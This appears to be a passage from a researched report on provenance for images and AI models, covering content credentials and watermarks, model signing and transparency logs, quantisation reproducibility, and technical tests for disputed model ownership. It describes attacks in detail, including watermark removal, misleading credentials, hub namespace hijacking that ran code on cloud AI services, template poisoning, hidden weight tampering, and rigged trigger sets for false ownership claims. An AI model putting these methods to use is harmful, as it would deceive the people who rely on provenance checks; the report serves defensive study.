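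Young and colleagues suggest showing readers which region changed, along with a small copy of the original. This would work well against the altered sky, but only if the picture still has a credential containing those details.

### When the credential and the watermark disagree

In March 2026, Nemecek, He and colleagues published an experiment on such conflicts, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 pictures with a public AI model and gave each a 256-bit watermark, using Meta's Pixel Seal. They signed one set of copies with an honest credential that named the AI model, and another set with a misleading credential that listed only an edit in a photo editor.

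All the signatures were valid. When the researchers submitted one of the misleading copies to a public checking website, the site described the picture as edited by a human. It warned only that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had issued the certificate themselves.

They then built a joint check that reads both signals and sorts pictures into four states. The last column below lists some possible explanations for each state.

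| Valid credential? | AI watermark? | Researchers' label | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone | An ordinary photo, or an AI picture with no mark |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance | An AI picture without a credential, or a real photo with a copied mark |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content | A signed photo, or an AI picture whose mark someone removed |
| Yes | Yes | Verified synthetic if the credential discloses AI, authenticated fake if it doesn't | An AI picture, or a real photo with a copied mark or a small AI edit |

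The joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test pictures, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

The test material was fairly easy. Even the worst-affected picture kept 90% of its watermark bits, and all 3,500 files were versions of the same 500 pictures. Only the 500 unmarked files could have produced a false detection. None did, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. The test used one watermark and included no pictures with a valid credential but no mark.

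A forger can put a picture in that untested state by removing the watermark before signing, and the joint check will find nothing wrong. Nemecek and colleagues call this outcome arguably more dangerous than the conflict they demonstrated. The removal results from Cao and colleagues suggest that it is also practical.

### Does the standard permit the omission?

Nemecek and colleagues say their misleading credential depends on leaving out one field, and that C2PA's specification permits this. The current rules only partly support their claim.

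C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4 of the specification, explains that every standard manifest must record whether a product created the file or opened an existing one. If the file is a newly generated AI picture, the manifest must also label its source as AI. The misleading manifest broke the rules because it recorded an edit without a "created" or "opened" entry. Both requirements predate the experiment, since C2PA's guidance for version 2.2 already included them.

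However, a forger could get a similar result from an editing program that follows the rules. If the forger opens an AI picture that has lost its credential, the program must record that it opened an existing file. If it knows where the picture came from, it can add an AI label but doesn't have to. Under version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, a validator reports a missing history as "unknownProvenance", an informational code that does not make the credential invalid. The checks that the specification lists for the record of opening a file don't include looking for an AI label or a watermark.

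The standard therefore forbids the maker of an AI picture from hiding its origin, but it doesn't require the next program to check where the picture came from. Nemecek and colleagues propose that signing programs look for existing watermarks before they sign. This would catch careless forgers if the programs had access to the right detectors.

### What the joint check can't decide

Suppose somebody copies an AI watermark onto Amara's real photo of the flood, and the joint check examines both that photo and the fake picture of the shopkeeper. Both images have valid credentials that don't mention AI, and both have detectable watermarks, so the check will classify both as authenticated fakes.

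That label assumes that the watermark is right and the credential is wrong. The assumption was safe in the experiment, because the researchers had generated every picture themselves. Elsewhere, the share of flagged pictures that are really fake depends on how often people disguise AI pictures and how often AI marks end up on real ones, and the detector doesn't measure either.

Flagging the conflict is still useful because it prompts an editor to investigate. The editor might ask Amara for her original file, or ask the AI company whether its records include the picture. But someone then has to weigh the answers. Nemecek and colleagues write of the two signals that "No deployed system adjudicates between them." Their check would only alert a person that a decision is needed.

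### Microsoft's high-confidence authentication

In their January 2026 study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues asked which results would justify a firm answer. They listed 60 possible combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 qualified for what they call high-confidence authentication, meaning that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's statements haven't changed. There are two ways to get there:

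- The file has a valid credential, and the hash in the credential matches the file.
- The file has lost its credential, but its watermark contains an identifier that leads to a stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

In the second case, the watermark only helps to find the credential, and the proof comes from the hash. If a social media site compresses the picture, the watermark will probably survive but the hash will no longer match, and the result drops to low confidence. So the watermark's main advantage, surviving changes to the file, is of limited use for high-confidence authentication. Fingerprints can't provide high confidence either, because different pictures can have the same one, but Young and colleagues recommend them for investigators who can compare the pictures by eye.

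A validator that follows this procedure stops once it finds a valid credential with a matching hash, so it would miss the conflict that Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated if the forger had signed with a product on the trust list. The Microsoft team's main protection is to be careful about signers. It will vouch for the truth of the statements, not just their integrity, when Microsoft has generated and signed the media on its own secure servers. That is reasonable for Microsoft's own pictures, but it relies on trust in the company to settle doubts about the file.

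The team suggests that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from weaker ones, and that investigators get access to the rest. This would protect Amara from a misleading AI label, but it could hurt the shopkeeper. A watermark in a compressed copy of the fake might be the best evidence of the shopkeeper's innocence, and the public wouldn't see it.

### Who controls the detector

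Watermarks usually have no equivalent of a signature's public key, which lets people check a signature without helping them forge one. Someone who can study a watermark's decoder learns a good deal about how to remove or imitate the mark, so companies tend to keep the decoder and any secret keys private or share them with a few partners.

In October 2025, Google's checking service was open only to trusted testers. The public can now ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, about a picture, but Google doesn't give them the decoder. According to Google, Gemini recognises only content from Google's own AI tools, although other companies have adopted SynthID. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026 and has its own checking website. If the shopkeeper doesn't know which generator the forger used, he or she has to ask each company in turn.

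Each company then judges claims about its own products. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reported that Google's detector gave contradictory answers about whether Google's AI had altered it. In July, Lead Stories found that Gemini could mix up the results for different files in the same chat. These may be faults in the chatbot that relays the result rather than in the watermark, but outsiders without the decoder have no good way to find out.

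Berg (2026), a photographer, complained to Google that its detector had flagged real photographs as made with Google AI after ordinary professional editing. Nobody has confirmed the complaint. It went to Google's program for reporting security flaws, so Google would decide whether its own detector was wrong. None of these cases shows that Google has skewed a result in its favour. But a company has an interest in not finding that its generator made a damaging fake, and it also holds the records that could best prove whether it did.

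The usual objection to a public detector is that it would be easier to attack. Gowal and colleagues say that releasing the decoder makes the watermark particularly easy to remove. Even without the decoder, an attacker who can submit unlimited pictures to the detector can learn from its answers, which security researchers call an oracle attack. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone.

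This is a good reason for caution, but secrecy protects less than it seems to. Cao and colleagues defeated SynthID on their test pictures without using its detector. Secrecy may matter more against forgery, where an attacker has to produce a mark that the detector will accept.

Companies can also share a detector with selected outsiders, such as journalists, without publishing it. An independent examiner with such access could run Berg's photographs through the detector, measure how often it flags other unmarked pictures, and report the results while keeping the detector secret. Google and Berg would first have to agree on an examiner and on what would happen if the examiner found the detector was wrong.

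## What does a signed hash prove about an AI model?

A valid signed hash proves that a model's files are the ones the key holder signed. Anyone with the files and the publisher's public key can check it, without the secret detector that most watermarks need. This protects users if someone swaps or damages the files on their way from a known publisher. It doesn't show how the publisher made the model, and the hash no longer matches if anyone compresses or retrains the model.

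### From weight files to a public log

Suppose Northfield releases a model as three files: the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which divides text into pieces that the model can process. It signs them with OpenSSF's model-signing tool. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends roughly this procedure:

1. The tool computes a hash of each file. It can hash a very large file in portions, so that several processors share the work.
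2. It writes a list of the files. Each entry gives the path to a file and that file's hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. A Northfield engineer, or the company's training software, logs in to an account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs the list and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. It gets back a proof that the log contains them.
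5. Northfield publishes the signature and the proof next to the model.

For files $f_1, f_2, f_3$ and a secret key $k$, the tool computes

$$L = \big((\text{path}_1, H(f_1)),\ (\text{path}_2, H(f_2)),\ (\text{path}_3, H(f_3))\big), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(k, L).$$

A buyer's program checks the downloaded files against $L$, then checks the signature and the name on the certificate. The log entry serves as a timestamp, so the check still works after the certificate expires.

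A publisher can cover a whole release by signing one list of its files, but only if every file is on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, which are files that arrange a user's message before the model processes it. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates, because they expect people to edit the templates. Signing and checking the whole release would stop the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open model hubs, the websites where developers share models.

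### Swapped files and stolen accounts

An intruder who takes over a download site can replace both Northfield's weights and the hash printed beside them, but can't sign the new weights as Northfield without its key or account. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) tells developers who think a stored hash is enough that it shows only that a file hasn't changed since they saved the hash, and the file may have been wrong already. Nesbitt concedes that signing has almost no visible benefit until somebody compromises a server.

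CoSAI says that signing "completely eliminated" the risk that a malicious distributor will alter a model. This is fair if the buyer checks the signature and knows which signer to expect. Google (2025) adds the condition that nobody has compromised the computers that train the model. If an intruder alters the weights before Northfield signs them, the altered model gets a valid signature. CoSAI therefore advises companies to sign as soon as training ends, and again when they publish.

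A thief can also steal the means of signing. Some package registries sign whatever a logged-in user uploads, and Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a release uploaded with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a real one. Sigstore's short-lived certificates should limit the damage, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned a single stolen token into permanent signing access.

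### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA and IBM are the clearest examples of companies that sign their releases. IBM began signing every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, the largest open model hub, and on its *Granite* page it advertises the newer 4.2 models as signed too.

A company can sign a model that another company developed. NVIDIA shows a "Signed" badge on its catalogue page for Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained, and users verify the signature with NVIDIA's certificate. A user who took the badge as proof of who made the model would wrongly credit NVIDIA.

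Users mostly have to check signatures themselves. IBM, which calls the feature experimental, tells them to install a program and type a command containing the expected signer's address. Model hubs could do more of this work. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, signed models automatically during upload, verified the signatures and displayed the result. Hugging Face took a smaller step in June 2026 by letting automated systems publish models without a stored password, according to its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This makes passwords harder to steal but doesn't sign the models.

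### A log with four entries

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. Web browsers rely on similar logs for website certificates.

Suppose the log has four entries, $e_1$ to $e_4$, and Northfield's is $e_3$. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs (the symbol $\|$ means "joined to"):

$$h_i = H(e_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}).$$

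The final hash, $R$, is called the root. To prove that the log contains $e_3$, the operator gives the buyer only $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The buyer computes $h_3$ from Northfield's entry, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with $R$. The proof grows slowly with the log, and for about a million entries it needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

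If the operator later alters $e_2$, the values of $h_2$, $h_{12}$ and $R$ all change, and anyone who kept the old root can tell. Adding an entry doesn't cause this problem. When a fifth arrives, the new root is

$$R' = H(R \| h_5),$$

so the operator can show that the first four entries are still there, in the same order, by supplying $h_5$.

These proofs depend on people keeping the roots. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) guarantees against undetected changes only if somebody exports the roots from the log and preserves them. A dishonest operator could also maintain two logs, each with its own valid root, and show them to different readers. The tree can't prevent these "split-view attacks" by itself, although Google says that Sigstore's public log makes them impossible. Readers have to compare roots to discover that they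 have seen different logs.

A log preserves false entries just as it does true ones, so it would keep a false statement by Quay that Quay had trained Northfield's model.

The log can still help Northfield find out what others have signed. Blauzvern and Martin-Jones (2025), in *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*, explain that software producers can look for unexpected entries under their own identities. This would expose a thief who signed as Northfield. Quay signs under its own name, so Northfield would have to search for the model instead. Sigstore describes a way to look up Rekor entries by the signed file, and Northfield might find Quay's entry this way and use it as evidence for a complaint. But Quay could avoid this search by changing one byte of the model before signing it.

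### Compressed and retrained models

Many people quantise or fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, and either process produces new files with new hashes. Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller computer. A weight of 0.2317 might be stored as the whole number 5, which is multiplied by a shared scale of 0.05 to give 0.25. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on examples of one task.

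People who run models on their own computers usually use quantised versions, often made by someone other than the developer. Northfield's signature can't verify these files. The person who quantised the model could sign the result, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this would show only who made the file. Someone who had added hidden malicious behaviour could sign it too.

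A user could instead quantise Northfield's signed weights again and see whether the hashes match. Liu and Tsai checked whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, GGUF being a common format for quantised models. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough about how the publisher had made the file for an outsider to repeat the process under the researchers' rules, partly because GGUF has no field for the software settings used.

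More of the files can be reproduced with information that the model pages leave out. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. With only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. When they also copied the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. On an ARM processor, they needed a particular compiler setting as well, and reproduced five.

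The compiler setting matters because it affects rounding. A program can calculate $a \times b + c$ as one combined operation, rounding once at the end, or as two operations, rounding after each, and the answers may differ in the last digit. A quantising program uses such calculations to choose the scale for each block of weights, so a tiny difference can change the scale and the stored numbers. In the main tests, turning off the combined operation made both processors produce identical files. In the one model tested for prediction quality, this had no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text.

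Some publishers also run the original model on sample text to find out which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model with the same text, and none of their 186 sets of values exactly matched the publisher's. Using their values instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the quantised model's 335 blocks of data. A publisher who wants others to check its work therefore has to supply the original values.

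Accepting a near match would be risky. The researchers found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed among the ordinary differences between computers, and that their statistical test missed a carefully aimed change. Even an exact match shows only that someone quantised the model honestly. If the original weights were designed to cause bad behaviour after quantising, repeating the process would reproduce it.

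Fine-tuning is harder to check because training usually involves randomness. If Quay fine-tunes a copy of Northfield's model, it can sign the result, and the new hash won't match anything Northfield has logged. Statistical tests may still suggest that the models are related.

### Signed histories

Engineers have proposed keeping a signed record of each change. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how SLSA, a security framework for ordinary software, does this with records that identify the system that built a program and list its instructions, settings and the hashes of its components. Sharif has submitted a draft to the IETF that would extend the idea to AI models, linking training data, training, fine-tuning, quantising and the model's answers. The draft is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard.

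Let $M_0$ be Northfield's original model and $a_0$ its signed record. If $M_i$ is the model after change $i$ and $d_i$ describes the change, a simple version of the next record is

$$a_i = \mathrm{Sign}\big(k_i,\ (H(M_{i-1}),\ H(M_i),\ d_i,\ H(a_{i-1}))\big).$$

A buyer can follow the hashes back to $M_0$. If somebody removes a record from the middle, the hashes on either side won't connect. But the hashes don't show whether the change described in $d_i$ turned one model into the next. The buyer has to trust whoever holds the signing key $k_i$ for that. CoSAI qualifies such claims with "as attested by identity A".

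Special hardware can reduce this need to trust the signer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement about which program ran on which inputs. If a company quantised Northfield's model inside one, buyers could check the signed statement instead of repeating the process. They would still have to trust the manufacturer to have protected the hardware's keys, and somebody would have to inspect the program to confirm that it only quantises.

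Parts of this technology are still at the demonstration stage. The company OPAQUE has published a standard for locking model weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Quay can defeat both methods by leaving Northfield out of the history. It could fine-tune the copied model on an ordinary computer, discard the old records and sign a new first record stating that it trained the model from scratch. It could also load the copied weights into protected hardware and get a truthful statement about everything it did afterwards. Signed histories are therefore most useful between companies that want to prove where their models came from. A buyer could insist on a complete history, but would still need someone to judge whether the first record was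 true.

### Old names with new owners

Many programs request a model from a hub by name, such as "Northfield/translator", and run whatever file the hub returns without checking a signature or a hash.

In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Saraf and Balassiano, security researchers at Palo Alto Networks, report that Hugging Face let anyone register the name of a deleted account. A stranger could therefore take over a name that other people's software still trusted.

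A switch to another publisher's model can be hard to notice. Suppose Northfield renames itself Norvane, transfers its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for "Northfield/translator" to "Norvane/translator", so users' programs keep working. If a stranger then registers "Northfield" and uploads a model called "translator", the redirect stops and those programs download the stranger's model.

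The researchers tested this on Vertex AI, Google's service for running AI models. They searched its list of approved Hugging Face models for authors whose accounts no longer existed, registered one of the names and uploaded a replacement model containing code that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI ran the model, they gained access to the isolated environment hosting it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed the harmful code after both demonstrations. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names a stranger could claim.

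Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks users from deploying them on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but in September 2025 they reported no change by either company and said the risk remained.

Their main advice to developers is to request a specific version of a model by its identifier, a long code computed from the files and their history. A stranger who takes over the model's name can't supply different files under the old identifier. The developer then has to decide when to accept an update, and whether the person now using the name published the earlier version.

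A signature can help with that decision if the user expects a key or identity that the stranger can't obtain. It may not help if the certificate names only the hub account. If a hub signed uploads in the way Kaggle tried and also reissued deleted names, the new owner of "Northfield" could get a valid certificate in that name. The log would record the signing correctly, and a program that checked only the name would accept the certificate.

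A hub could prevent this by putting a permanent account number in each certificate, or by never reissuing a name. Never reissuing names would be simple to administer, but it would stop Northfield from recovering an account that an employee had deleted by mistake. To allow exceptions, the hub would need someone to examine the evidence and decide who is entitled to the name.

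## Can technical tests decide who owns a disputed model?

Technical tests can often show that one model descends from another through retraining, compression or imitation. They can't show who owns either model, because that also depends on licences and contracts. A dishonest accuser can also rig many of the published tests and win against a company that copied nothing.

The tests are useful once retraining has changed a model's hash, because a retrained copy usually still makes some of the original's odd mistakes.

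### An accuser, a suspect and a judge

Researchers call the use of technical tests to decide who owns a disputed model "model ownership resolution." *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 methods and describes their common steps.

Suppose Northfield sells a model that labels photographs, and it suspects that Quay's rival service runs a retrained copy. The steps are:

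1. Before releasing its model, Northfield prepares a trigger set. This is a collection of pictures, each paired with a wrong answer that Northfield's model gives and unrelated models shouldn't.
2. Northfield computes a commitment, which is a value such as a hash that fixes the model and the trigger set without revealing them. It gets a trusted timestamp for the commitment.
3. When Northfield accuses Quay, it gives the model and the trigger set to a judge.
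4. The judge confirms that they match the commitment, and that the commitment is older than any that Quay has for its own model.
5. The judge runs both models on the trigger pictures and counts the matching wrong answers.

For the last step the judge needs only a customer's access to Quay's service, and Quay doesn't have to know about the test.

Northfield can build the trigger set in two ways. In a watermarking scheme by Yossi Adi and colleagues, the owner takes pictures unlike the model's usual inputs, gives each a random wrong label and trains the model to output those labels. In a fingerprinting scheme, the owner leaves the model unchanged and searches for mistakes it already makes.

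Write $x_i$ for a trigger picture, $y_i$ for the answer that Northfield registered and $f(x_i)$ for the correct answer. With $n$ pictures, the score of a model $F$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[F(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f(x_i) \neq y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The judge upholds the claim if both models score above a threshold $T$.

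A teacher reasons the same way when two pupils hand in identical wrong answers. The matching mistakes suggest copying, unless the rest of the class would have made them too.

### Choosing the threshold

Retraining changes some of a model's answers, so a stolen copy may not match the whole trigger set. A model trained independently may also match a few answers by chance. Before hearing any claims, the judge has to choose a threshold for how many matches count as copying. The judge does this by training some models independently, copying others, and comparing how the two groups score.

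Liu and colleagues compare three rules. The values below are for Adi's scheme on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.

| Threshold | How the judge sets it | Value | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Highest score among the independent models | 10% | Condemning an innocent model |
| Mixed | Average over both groups | 29% | Some of each |
| Extracted | Lowest score among the copies | 48% | Missing a stolen model |

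A judge using a 10% threshold would catch nearly every thief but might rule against an innocent company whose model happened to score 11%. If the threshold were 48%, a thief could escape by retraining the copy until fewer than 48% of its answers matched. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed threshold the most sensible in practice.

No threshold can separate copied models from innocent ones without errors if their scores overlap. When dataset inference, which looks for traces of the owner's training data, was tested on CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring innocent model reached 90% and the lowest-scoring copy only 72.8%.

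### Winning with a rigged test

Designers of these methods had mostly worried about thieves who disguise a stolen model. Liu and colleagues instead acted as a dishonest accuser. They trained the accuser's model on one half of CIFAR-10 and the suspect's model, which had a different design, on the other half. The suspect's model had therefore not been stolen, and the accuser prepared its claim without access to that model.

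At the mixed threshold, a model that scores above 29% is treated as stolen. The model that had not been stolen averaged 94.3% over five runs, so a judge who followed the procedure correctly would have ruled that it belonged to Northfield's counterpart in the experiment. The ruling would have been the same at the strictest threshold, 48%.

The accuser did this with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. A picture that fools one model often fools others built for the same task. The dishonest accuser therefore registers mistakes that almost any model will make, whereas an honest owner registers mistakes peculiar to its own model. Another model can make the accuser's registered mistakes without having been copied.

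To find such pictures, the researchers trained ten additional models and adjusted each picture until it fooled those as well. This took just over three hours on a single graphics processor, not counting the time to train the accuser's own model. Even an accuser's model that was right only 75% of the time could support a false claim against one that was right 86.3% of the time.

The timestamp doesn't protect the accused company, because the accuser did register first. The accuser can prepare one trigger set, wait for other companies to release models, and then accuse any of them.

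The team attacked six of the 16 methods, using three collections of pictures, and every false claim succeeded at the mixed threshold. One target was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service. The team could only send it pictures and read the answers, yet the false claim using Adi's scheme scored 68.4%, above the threshold of 42.4%.

The strictest threshold did a little better. According to the paper's text, it stopped false claims against one method, but in the detailed CIFAR-10 results it also stopped them against DAWN, where the innocent model scored 69.3%, below the 76% threshold. In the first case the threshold was 100%, so a thief could have escaped by changing a single answer.

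These experiments used image classifiers, not the large language models at the centre of recent disputes. The attack also requires data similar to the suspect's training data, which an accuser may be unable to get if that data is rare or private.

### Remedies that need an active judge

Liu and colleagues suggest several defences, and most of them give the judge more work.

The judge could train its own models and try the trigger set on them. If those models also "fail", the test is rigged and the judge can reject the claim. But an accuser who files many claims could learn enough about the judge's models to design pictures that don't make them fail. The researchers therefore recommend that the judge limit the number of claims or make them expensive.

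The judge could instead create the trigger set, so that the accuser can't rig it. For fingerprints, the judge can do this after a dispute arises. Watermarks have to be embedded during training, so every owner who wanted one would have to involve the judge before releasing a model, although few would end up in a dispute.

In principle, Northfield could replace some of this trust with a cryptographic proof that it had followed the prescribed method. But with a watermark, the proof can't show that Northfield chose its starting pictures honestly. With a fingerprint, it would have to cover the model's whole training, which Liu and colleagues call "overwhelmingly expensive".

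Suspects can also protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this reduced the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%. The researchers present this as evidence that the defence can work, but 32.5% is still above the mixed threshold of 29%. The model's accuracy also fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training.

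All these procedures also need a trustworthy timestamp. Without one, the accuser can study the suspect's finished model and design pictures that fool only that model, and a judge who tries them on other models will find nothing wrong. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with such a timestamp. Sigstore's public log can now supply one, but it doesn't check whether the accuser made the trigger set honestly.

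*GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024) describes the judge's job in more detail. Its method is for models that analyse networks, such as a social network's users and friendships. It assumes that all owners must register a timestamped commitment before deploying a model, and Waheed and colleagues say that this deals with dishonest accusers. Experiments by Liu's team, which also included Asokan, show that registration isn't enough by itself. But GROVE adds a second safeguard by having the judge pick the test data. The judge also inspects both models for unusual components that might disguise a copy.

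That inspection requires Quay to hand over its model or let the judge examine it through special cryptography or protected hardware. Quay has little reason to cooperate if it is guilty, and it may refuse to reveal trade secrets even if innocent. A judge with no legal authority over Quay could request access but not compel it.

### Making the answers spell a logo

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changed the test itself, after first showing that some newer fingerprinting methods had the same weakness. These methods measure how differently two models respond to a set of pictures, and treat a small distance as evidence of copying. Shao and colleagues made pictures so easy that every model classified them confidently and correctly. In a test on dog photographs, this reduced the average distance to innocent models under one method, ModelDiff, from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies averaged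 0.108, so the test now rated innocent models as more similar, on average, than real copies. The attack worked less well against another method, Zest, where innocent models stayed further away than the average copy.

In FIT-Print, the owner chooses a pattern of 256 bits, such as a small black-and-white logo, then adjusts the test pictures until the model's responses, converted to bits by a fixed rule, match that pattern. A copy of the model should produce nearly the same pattern. To make a false claim, an accuser would need pictures that make unrelated models produce the accuser's chosen pattern, which is much harder than finding pictures that many models get right or wrong.

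The judge allows some wrong bits because a thief may have retrained the copy. If each bit from an unrelated model is like the toss of a fair coin, the chance that at most $m$ of the $k$ bits are wrong is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{m} \binom{k}{d}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k}.$$

Shao and colleagues wanted this chance to be no more than one in a billion, which allows up to 80 wrong bits out of 256. The worst copy in their main experiment had about 58 wrong bits.

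FIT-Print identified all 48 copies, including some that had been retrained for a different task. It raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with unrelated models, though its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2%. The five older methods that also relied only on a model's responses had false-alarm rates between 4% and 39.6%.

The coin-toss calculation covers only accidental matches, so Shao and colleagues also tried to produce a match deliberately. They adjusted the pictures on unrelated models, hoping that other models would then spell the logo too. The attack failed, but they have no formal proof that a better one would also fail. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, with a smaller trial on two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT.

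FIT-Print also needs an institution to register the model, the pictures and the pattern with a timestamp. Shao and colleagues say such an institution "is not currently established" and expect intellectual property offices or AI regulators to take on the task. The improved test reduces the opportunity for cheating but still needs a registrar and someone to compare the results.

### Testing whether language models are related

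Other researchers test whether one model was derived from another without needing the owner to prepare anything. Developers normally start training from random numbers, and a derived model keeps traces of the original's starting numbers.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from separate random numbers. It reports a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would look at least this similar by chance. Among 210 pairs from 21 public models, the tests identified every related pair, even after extensive retraining of one model. Another version still works when someone deliberately rearranges a copy's weights, but its p-values are not exact. This version can also find the parts that one model reuses from another, such as the pieces of Llama 3.1 that Meta used in a smaller Llama 3.2 model.

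These tests need the weights of both models. If Quay offers its model only as an online service, Northfield has to compare the two models' answers instead. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of model families, evaluated a test of this kind that Nikolic and colleagues published in 2025. The test identified 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, an owner who screened 10,000 unrelated models would wrongly suspect about four of them. Because this estimate is based on a single error, the true rate could easily be several times higher.

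An error rate that is fine for choosing which models to investigate may be too high for an accusation. *Stemma* (2026), which evaluates another test that uses only answers, notes that false claims can have serious legal and reputational consequences. It therefore also measures how many related models a test finds when limited to flagging at most 1% of unrelated pairs. Among the paper's 672 unrelated pairs, that limit would still allow six false alarms.

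A model can also have several ancestors, because developers sometimes merge models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests for naming only the best match. Its method lists likely relatives and aims to include all the true ones at least 95% of the time. In an experiment with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. Since only two could be correct, the lists included about one unrelated model for every ten analyses, or more.

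Some tests require the accuser to reveal a lot too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests that work without the suspect's weights but need the accuser's training data. Developers may not want to disclose that data, partly because it could expose them to copyright claims. They could run the tests privately to decide whether to pursue a case, but if they pursued one, a judge would need either the data or some reason to trust their result.

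The tests are more precise when an owner knows who received each copy. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a group of monitoring stations that share a model for detecting interference with satellite navigation. Each station's copy contains a different secret mark, and a registry links the marks to the stations. In experiments, the system traced all 160 leaked copies from one station and 712 of 720 that combined the copies of two stations. It never attributed a leak to an innocent station. A leaker could still erase the marks by training a new model to reproduce the old one's outputs.

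Karim and colleagues also let a station prove that it holds the secret credential behind a public mark, but they say this doesn't establish who trained the model. Their tracing results can't show whether the station or the central server leaked the model, since both had the same copy.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 4 July 2025, an anonymous account called HonestAGI published a paper alleging that Huawei's language model Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The paper reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the two models' weights. It also cited a line in Huawei's published code that credited copyright to Alibaba's Qwen team (zhangxinyue, 2025).

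Huawei's research lab replied the next day that it had not built Pangu by continuing to train another manufacturer's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). The lab acknowledged consulting other open-source code, Yicai Global reported in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's paper then disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that an archived copy remained available.

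Press reports from that week mention no ruling by a court, a regulator or an examiner both sides had accepted. The public had an anonymous accusation and a denial, neither of which was binding.

The evidence was also hard to interpret. Whether a correlation of 0.927 is unusually high depends on how unrelated models score on the same measure, and the judge in Liu and colleagues' procedure would have had to find that out before setting a threshold. The copyright line is better evidence that Huawei had reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can reuse another company's code and still train its own weights.

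### Upstage's Solar and Zhipu's GLM

The Korean company Upstage entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government contest to develop national AI models. Entrants had to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, who runs another Korean AI company, alleged that Solar derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his main evidence was that some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which help keep the numbers inside a model within a steady range, were 96.8% similar.

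Ko had used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

LayerNorm parameters are often positive and close to one another in size, so almost any two lists of them will have a high cosine similarity. For example, $a = (1.0, 1.2, 0.9)$ and $b = (1.1, 0.9, 1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of about 98%, even though $b$ is lowest where $a$ is highest.

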